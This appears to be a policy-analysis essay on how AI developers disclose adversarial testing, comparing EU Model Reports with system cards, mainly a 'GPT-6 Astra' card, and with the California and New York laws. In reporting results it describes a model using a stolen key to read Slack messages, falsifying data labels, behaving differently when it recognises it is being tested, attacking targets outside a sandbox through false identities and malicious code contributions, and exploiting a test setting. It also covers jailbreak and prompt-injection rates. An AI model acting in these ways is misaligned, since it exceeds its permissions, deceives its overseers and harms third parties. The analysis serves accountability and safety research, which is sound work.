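The danger of misuse is a good reason to withhold the 12 successful conversations with Model M. Readers could imitate the method, and the new filter might not stop a reworded version. Misuse is a weaker reason to withhold the success rate. Knowing that the model produced attack code in 64 of 100 attempts without safeguards might encourage someone to try to remove them, but would not show them how. A provider could also publish more about a weakness once it had fixed and retested it.

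Trade secrets justify withholding other parts of the report. Signatories must tell the AI Office how they intend to develop the model over the next six months, and must disclose matters such as new architectures or training techniques if these materially change the wider risks. Competitors would value this information, but the provider can remove it without removing the test results. Google, for example, already publishes safety reports that discuss its evaluations without revealing its whole development plan.

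Removing sections before publication would do less to protect candour, because a provider that expected journalists and litigants to read its Model Report might have lawyers rewrite every admission of doubt. It might also decide that fewer transcripts were material enough to include. The Code reduces this problem by keeping the full report separate from the public summary, so companies could publish more informative summaries without revealing their internal doubts.

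Even a separate summary could affect how companies test. Suppose Model M's provider hired skilled attackers and reported that 4.5 per cent of attacks succeeded, while a competitor used novices and reported 0.1 per cent. Customers might choose the competitor's model although its safeguards were weaker, and Model M's provider would have a reason to set easier tests next time. Publishing the testers' skills, time and access beside the rate would help, though many readers would still notice only the percentage.

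The main argument for publication is that outsiders can find mistakes the AI Office has missed. A statistician could notice that a provider had treated repeated attempts by the same tester as independent. A security researcher could try to reproduce a result on the released model. Even a summary allows some checking, as readers can find differences between the Code and OpenAI's public framework.

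Some developers accept part of this argument. Writing about the Code, Anthropic called for public visibility into companies' safety practices and enough flexibility for the private sector. In proposals for American legislation, it also wanted the law to forbid developers from lying about whether they follow their own frameworks. Such a ban would matter in Europe too, because the Act's fines for misleading information apply to answers to the Commission's requests, and neither the Act nor the Code sets a specific penalty for a misleading public summary.

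Publication also lets people judge the regulator, which cannot repeat all the tests itself. If the AI Office accepted a weak, unpublished report on Model M, people outside the Office and the provider might not find out until something went wrong. The European Parliament, the Ombudsman and the courts can hold the Commission to account, but they usually act only after a complaint or a visible failure.

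Before the Code, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite international commitments to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the model had been tested before release. Journalists could challenge the company because a public document it had promised was missing, but they would have no similar way to notice a missing Model Report.

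The AI Office could meet much of this concern with a public register, which neither the Act nor the Code requires. For each covered model, the register could list the date of the latest Model Report, the risks the provider assessed, the external evaluators, and any use of the exemption for similarly safe or safer models. This information would not help an attacker and would be of little interest to competitors. To check the results themselves, outsiders would also need the success rates and a description of how hard the testers had tried.

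## Comparing the EU reports with system cards

Model Reports are confidential and the public summaries can be very short, so outsiders learn about adversarial tests mostly from system cards. Comparing a card with the Code's reporting rules shows which parts of a Model Report a company is willing to publish.

A signatory may leave information out of a system card, such as an outside tester's name, but still give it to the AI Office. The comparison below therefore covers only public disclosure.

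### The GPT-6 Astra card and ten Model Report fields

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good test case because OpenAI's decision to release the model depended heavily on safeguards. Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber security in its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance at each step. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026, the day it announced the release.

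In the table, "full" means the card gives the information for nearly all of its main tests. "Partial" means it covers only some of them, or gives less detail than the Code requires in a Model Report. The card is a web page without page numbers, so the references are to sections.

| Model Report field | Mark | Contents of the card | Sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests listed | Full | Named tests for biology, cyber security, self-improvement, alignment and jailbreaks | 5, 8, 10.1 |
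| Method | Full | Tasks, data and scoring rules for most tests | 8, 10.1 |
| Results with uncertainty | Partial | Confidence intervals for fixed jailbreak tests; single figures for most biology tests | 5.1.1, 10.1.1, 11.3.1 |
| Elicitation | Partial | A general statement, with details for some cyber tests | 10.1, 10.1.2.5 |
| Human baselines | Partial | Expert scores for four biology tests; cyber results compared mainly with an earlier model | 10.1.1.1, 10.1.2 |
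| Random samples | Partial | Examples that OpenAI selected | 8.6 |
| Results with and without safeguards | Partial | Both kinds of result, but seldom for the same test | 5.1, 10.1.1.2, 10.2 |
| External testers named | Partial | Five organisations named, four unnamed | 5.2, 8.8, 10.1, 10.2.4.3 |
| Their access and time | Partial | Days and access for Apollo Research; access but no duration for several others | 8.8.1, 10.1.1.4, 10.2.4.3 |
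| Reasons for release | Partial | A public summary of an internal report on safeguards | 10.2 |

These marks apply to one card, and a table for a card from Anthropic, Google, Mistral or Meta could look quite different. "Full" does not mean the card covers every risk in the Code. The three categories in the card's Preparedness section are biological and chemical risks, cyber security and AI self-improvement. The alignment and monitoring sections deal with much of what the Code calls loss of control, but harmful manipulation has no category of its own.

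**Uncertainty.** Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, and OpenAI gives a 95 per cent interval of 88.4 to 94.4 per cent. Readers have to work out the uncertainty of the biology results themselves. In one biology test, Astra correctly answered 38 of 60 multiple-choice questions (63.33 per cent), which was below OpenAI's 80 per cent threshold for concern. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 54 out of 60 (90 per cent).

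Whether Astra is above the threshold therefore depends on the treatment of 16 questions. Even the higher score is uncertain, because the Wilson interval for 54 of 60 runs from about 80 to 95 per cent. This uncertainty makes little practical difference here, since OpenAI already applies its "High" biological safeguards to Astra. It would matter a great deal if a company used a score just below a threshold to justify weaker safeguards.

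OpenAI also reports how well the model withstands repeated attacks. In a test with attackers who adapt over several messages, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of a given number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used a similar measure for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. It estimated that in 8.5 per cent of cases attackers would succeed at least once in 15 attempts, compared with 27.0 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. As with Model M, the reported figure depends heavily on the number of attempts.

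**Elicitation and baselines.** OpenAI says it tried several elicitation methods "where relevant" and calls the results a lower bound on what Astra can do. An expert could judge how hard the testers tried from the description of one browser test, but not from this general statement. In that test, OpenAI gave Astra the browser's source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and did not allow its experts to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

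The human baselines are more useful in biology than in cyber security. For a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, OpenAI recruited 12 experts with PhDs and set its threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, which was 36.4 per cent. Astra scored 48.44 per cent. In cyber security, the outside tester Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. This is a large improvement, but readers would need a human result for the same challenges to know how many a skilled human could solve.

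**Samples.** OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff in a simulation and used an automated monitor to look for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious, and the card describes four of them. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

These examples are not random, so OpenAI could have chosen mild ones. But five random samples would be almost useless, because they would have only about a 0.3 per cent chance of including any of the 34 flagged responses. A random sample of the flagged responses, along with the total, would be more useful.

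The card gives results for several configurations of the model. For example, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests for proof-of-concept attack code under the standard safeguards and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for approved security workers. The model can therefore write such code, and the safeguards determine who can use that ability. The requests were for defensive work, however, so the results do not show how often a determined attacker would get past the standard safeguards.

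**Reasons for release.** Section 10.2 of the card is a "public summary" of an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI's leadership used to decide that the safeguards were sufficient. The summary describes threat scenarios, such as self-spreading attack code and a major intrusion into financial systems, and explains each layer of protection. A Model Report must also justify its safety margin and describe the conditions that would invalidate the case for release. Section 10.2 gives no numerical margin.

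In the section on monitoring, OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. It released the model anyway, partly because tests showed that Astra was more likely to respect security and safety limits. A weakness in this argument is that Astra often recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way. The AI Office would have good reason to ask how much the decision to release Astra relied on such tests.

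### Two entries on outside testing

The card describes some outside adversarial tests in much more detail than others. Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage, and four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks.

| Item | Apollo Research | Four private organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' names | Given | Not given |
| Version | Near-final and representative of the release | Model with its safeguards |
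| Time | Three days | Not given |
| Access | Fast access with a visible chain of thought for two of the three days | Testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack |
| Amount of testing | Six test environments; 10,000 main runs and 20,000 control runs in the one described most fully | Not given |
| Result | 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria |
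| Comparison | 36 falsifications in 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given |
| Main limitation | Short testing period; model often recognised the test | OpenAI describes jailbreaks as an endemic problem for AI models |

The Apollo entry gives enough detail for a reader to calculate confidence intervals. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs (95 per cent interval about 0.11 to 0.27 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 per cent (about 27 to 46 per cent), assuming the runs were independent. The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol is wide because Apollo made only 100 runs, but the difference between the models is far too large to be due to chance.

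A reader can also see why that difference might not reflect better behaviour outside the test. In 41.1 or 50.6 per cent of samples, depending on how much reasoning Apollo allowed, Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated. Some of its good conduct may therefore depend on detecting that it is being tested. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it could not properly compare the two models on this and used the older GPT-5.5 instead.

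The entry on the four organisations is much weaker. Its main finding is that they discovered no qualifying jailbreaks, which could be the result of a month of skilled work or a few afternoons. If they made 100 independent attempts without success, the true success rate could still be almost 3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. After 10,000 such attempts, the limit would be about 0.03 per cent. The entry does not give the number of attempts, so a reader cannot tell which figure is closer.

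To decide whether a jailbreak was "qualifying", OpenAI first checked whether it unlocked behaviour that its policies prohibit, and then whether the model remained capable while jailbroken. A jailbreak that obtained one forbidden answer but made the model much less capable might not have counted. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing attacks, so the outside testers' result does not mean that nobody got past the safeguards. The company added protections against these jailbreaks.

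The four organisations had also tested earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI presents these long relationships as an advantage because testers who know the safeguards can attack them better, but such relationships could also make a tester financially dependent on the company. Brundage and colleagues note that the public can seldom see the contracts under which outsiders receive non-public access, and readers of this card cannot even look up the organisations.

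A better entry would only need to add the organisations' names, the number of testers, the days they worked, the number of attempts, and how many attacks obtained any prohibited answer. None of these facts would help an attacker. If OpenAI had security reasons for withholding the names, it could still publish the numbers.

### What cards offer beyond the Code

System cards can make public unfavourable findings that the Code would let a company disclose only to the AI Office. The British AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (about 12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access. Its methods included inventing false identities and making useful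 contributions to a software project so that the developers would later accept malicious code.

The institute is unsure what the result implies for real systems. Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation, and it may have attacked only because it believed nobody would be harmed. Publishing this doubt along with the finding lets other researchers design a test to settle the question, but a public summary under Measure 10.2 could reduce the episode to a sentence about loss-of-control risks.

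System cards also cover subjects outside systemic risk. OpenAI reports on false statements, medical advice, conversations about self-harm and the model's behaviour with users under 18. A hospital or school choosing a product may care more about these results than about those on biological weapons.

Some of the most useful details concern tests that went wrong. In a biology test, OpenAI asked the model to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without saying how many would. Some early versions of the model found a setting whose name contained "single_true" and inferred that only one protein would bind. OpenAI retired the test, partly for this reason. Other companies can now check their own tests for the same mistake, which they could not do if OpenAI had explained it only to a regulator.

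OpenAI's own publications show how short documents lose detail. Its *Safety Overview*, a short public introduction to the model, reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulation of coding tasks. This is accurate, but readers need the full card to judge how reassuring it is. The card gives the counts, 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, and adds that flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common. It also reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for the older model.

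Anthropic also publishes short summaries alongside its system cards, under the heading "Model Report" on its Transparency Hub. The entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5, for instance, gives the model's release date and acceptable uses and refers readers to the system card for its capabilities. The Code uses the same term, but that alone does not make these pages the report that goes to the AI Office or a summary under Measure 10.2.

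### Late, missing and thinner cards

A voluntary practice is only as reliable as each company's decision to follow it. Companies released several important models in 2025 before their documentation was ready, or without any:

- **Gemini 2.5 Pro.** Google released this model in March 2025, the case Fortune reported, and published a model card about three weeks later.
- **GPT-4.1.** OpenAI released the model in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
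- **Grok 4.** xAI released the model on 9 July 2025 and dated its model card 20 August, six weeks later.

When system cards are voluntary, the company decides which models get one, as the GPT-4.1 case shows. Writing cards faster would not solve this problem. However, a company cannot avoid the Act's duties by calling a model a minor release.

System cards published on time can still lack detail. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, contrasted Google's brief overview of its tests with the 150 pages Anthropic had published about its own new model. But he complained that both companies described tests that had taught them a lot but withheld the results. In 2026, in *GPT 5.5*, he called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's recent ones.

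These are one reader's judgements, and length is a crude measure of disclosure. A 20-page card with clear success rates, sample sizes and testing times could be more useful than a 150-page card without them. The complaint about withheld results is more serious because it applies to long cards as well as short ones. When a company mentions a test but not its result, the card may seem more thorough without providing any more evidence.

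Supporting documents can also arrive late. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that links to a Sabotage Risk Report were added on 10 February 2026, the day the report was published. Anyone who relied on the card before then did so without that report. The delay was short, and the Code also allows some Model Reports to arrive late, but readers of a system card are not guaranteed an interim report.

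Companies may also change a card after publication. OpenAI revised the Astra card on 9, 22 and 29 September 2026. It removed a chart comparing models, corrected medical scores affected by a configuration error, and ran newer versions of several alignment tests. In one of these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safety check in 5 per cent of runs in the original section and 7.3 per cent in the appendix. The rise comes from a change to the test, so the old figure for one model and the new figure for another are not comparable.

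OpenAI lists its changes at the top of the card, which makes this problem manageable. The Code requires a similar changelog when a signatory updates its Model Report. Brundage and colleagues would go further for outside audits. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and they want the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A developer could do the same in a system card by stating, for example, that the jailbreak results apply only to the safeguards in place on the release date.

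A company may give only short reasons for release because it relies on an earlier assessment. In the summary of its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026), Anthropic says that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties and is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. This reasoning resembles the Code's exemption for similarly safe or safer models, but the Code requires a separate comparison for each systemic risk.

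### What California and New York require

System cards are no longer entirely voluntary for the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies that train frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations. Most developers of such models need to report only basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses.

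A developer with annual revenue above USD 500 million must also summarise:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took under its published safety framework

For a model that SB 53 covers, a large developer must publish something about its tests by the day of release, in a system card or elsewhere. The developer largely decides how much detail to give. SB 53 does not require outside testing, and a company could describe the "extent" of such testing in a sentence, without naming the testers or saying how much time and access they had. The Astra card's entry on four unnamed organisations might well be enough. The law also does not require confidence intervals, human baselines or sample transcripts.

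SB 53 is nevertheless stricter than Measure 10.2 in three ways. Companies must publish whether or not they consider publication necessary to reduce a risk. A company that removes trade secrets or security information must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer that breaks the rules faces a penalty of up to USD 1 million per violation. That sum is trivial for OpenAI or Google, but a public finding that a safety report was misleading would be harder for them to dismiss.

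The law covers a narrower range of risks than the Code and does not list harmful manipulation. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than USD 1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of several specified ways, including a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out serious crimes or cyber-attacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

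New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it after passing it to follow the Californian law closely, so it too relies on a published safety framework and a report at release that covers the use of third-party evaluators. A large developer could probably write one report for both states. RAISE will therefore extend enforcement more than it increases what the public can read.

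Model M's training compute is above the EU's threshold but only a little over a third of the threshold in the California and New York laws. It therefore falls outside both laws, and its provider has no duty in either state to publish a transparency report. For models in this range, a system card is still voluntary.

For larger models, European readers benefit from the American laws because companies publish the reports on their websites. A journalist in Brussels may learn more about a test from a report written to comply with California law than from a European summary.

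### Whether signatories disclose more

There is little direct evidence on whether companies that sign the Code publish more about their tests than companies that do not. One possible source is *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), which compares 39 language models for use in German public administration. It scores the models on tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions. It also examines four governance issues: false statements, energy use, the provider's transparency, and political knowledge and values.

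The study shows that researchers can compare transparency across many models with a fixed set of questions. But its purpose is to help German public bodies choose a model, not to measure the effect of the Code. A ministry may want to know where a model's training data came from, how much energy it uses and whether the provider has met its general duties under Article 53. A company could answer these questions well without disclosing how many attacks got past its safeguards.

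Counting models can also exaggerate the amount of evidence. If a provider documents all five of its models in a comparison the same way, they amount to a single observation of that provider's habits. Some of the models compared may also fall outside the Code's safety chapter. Any link between signing the Code and a high transparency score would therefore be a weak guide to how providers report adversarial tests.

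Even a perfect score for each company would not establish that the Code was the cause. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were publishing cards before the Code existed, and a company that already publishes a lot gives up less by signing. California's SB 53 also began to apply less than six months after the Commission published the Code, so a fuller card in 2026 might be due more to that law than to the Code.

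A better study would score each company's cards from before and after July 2025 on the ten fields used above, then compare the changes at signatories with those at companies that did not sign, such as Meta. It should also separate models above California's threshold from those below it. The number of companies would still be small, so one unusually good or bad card from Meta could change the result.

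### What reporting standards would add

STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is one of two proposed standards that address different weaknesses in system cards. It sets out what developers should report about each chemical or biological benchmark, and would most change how they report elicitation, baselines and the meaning of a result. For Astra's 60-question test, readers could expect to find the exact model version, the active safeguards and the result that would have changed OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI already publishes several of these details, including the 80 per cent threshold.

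STREAM does not cover the jailbreak tests by the four unnamed organisations. A version of STREAM for red teaming would need rules on counting attempts, describing the attackers' skills and reporting partial successes. These items distinguished the adequate entries for Model M from the weak ones.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared public record of test results from many sources. Its software collects scores from developers and outside groups, matches different names for the same model or test, and links each score to information about how it was obtained. It also flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, results reported by only one party, and scores that are hard to compare.

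The record replaces a "model, test, score" entry with a path of up to five levels: the family of tests, any composite index, the individual benchmark, the part of the benchmark, and the scoring rule. The scoring rule matters for Astra's score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known software flaws. Astra had five attempts at each flaw and got full marks if any one of them took full control of the program, so some attempts may have failed. OpenAI had also changed the scoring slightly since its previous card, which raised scores a little, and it suspects that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training.

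Reuel and colleagues applied their system to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. They found:

| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Basic settings reported, where both the developer and an outside party had published a result | 0.0% by developers; 16.6% by outside parties |
| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% |
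| Combinations of model and benchmark that only one party had reported | 98.2% |
| Cases with results from several organisations in which scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold | 51.9% |

The last two findings matter most for system cards. Readers can rarely check a company's score against anyone else's, and when they can, the scores differ noticeably about half the time. A different prompt or time limit can change a score, so a difference does not necessarily mean that anyone was dishonest. But outsiders cannot tell whether the test settings explain the difference without knowing what those settings were.

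The figures are low partly because the researchers ask for a lot. Their record covers a test from design to maintenance, and a missing field may not matter for a particular result. The settings they check, such as the prompt format and the randomness of the model's output, also suit automated benchmarks better than human red teaming. Even if Model M's provider published every setting from its January exercise, nobody could repeat what 50 people improvised over two weeks.

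The shared record would still make some evasions easier to notice. If a company reported a jailbreak test for one model and dropped it for the next, readers would see the gap beside the earlier result, whereas now they have to compare two long system cards to find it. But the record can only include published information, so the four organisations that tested Astra would add very little until OpenAI or the testers released their figures.
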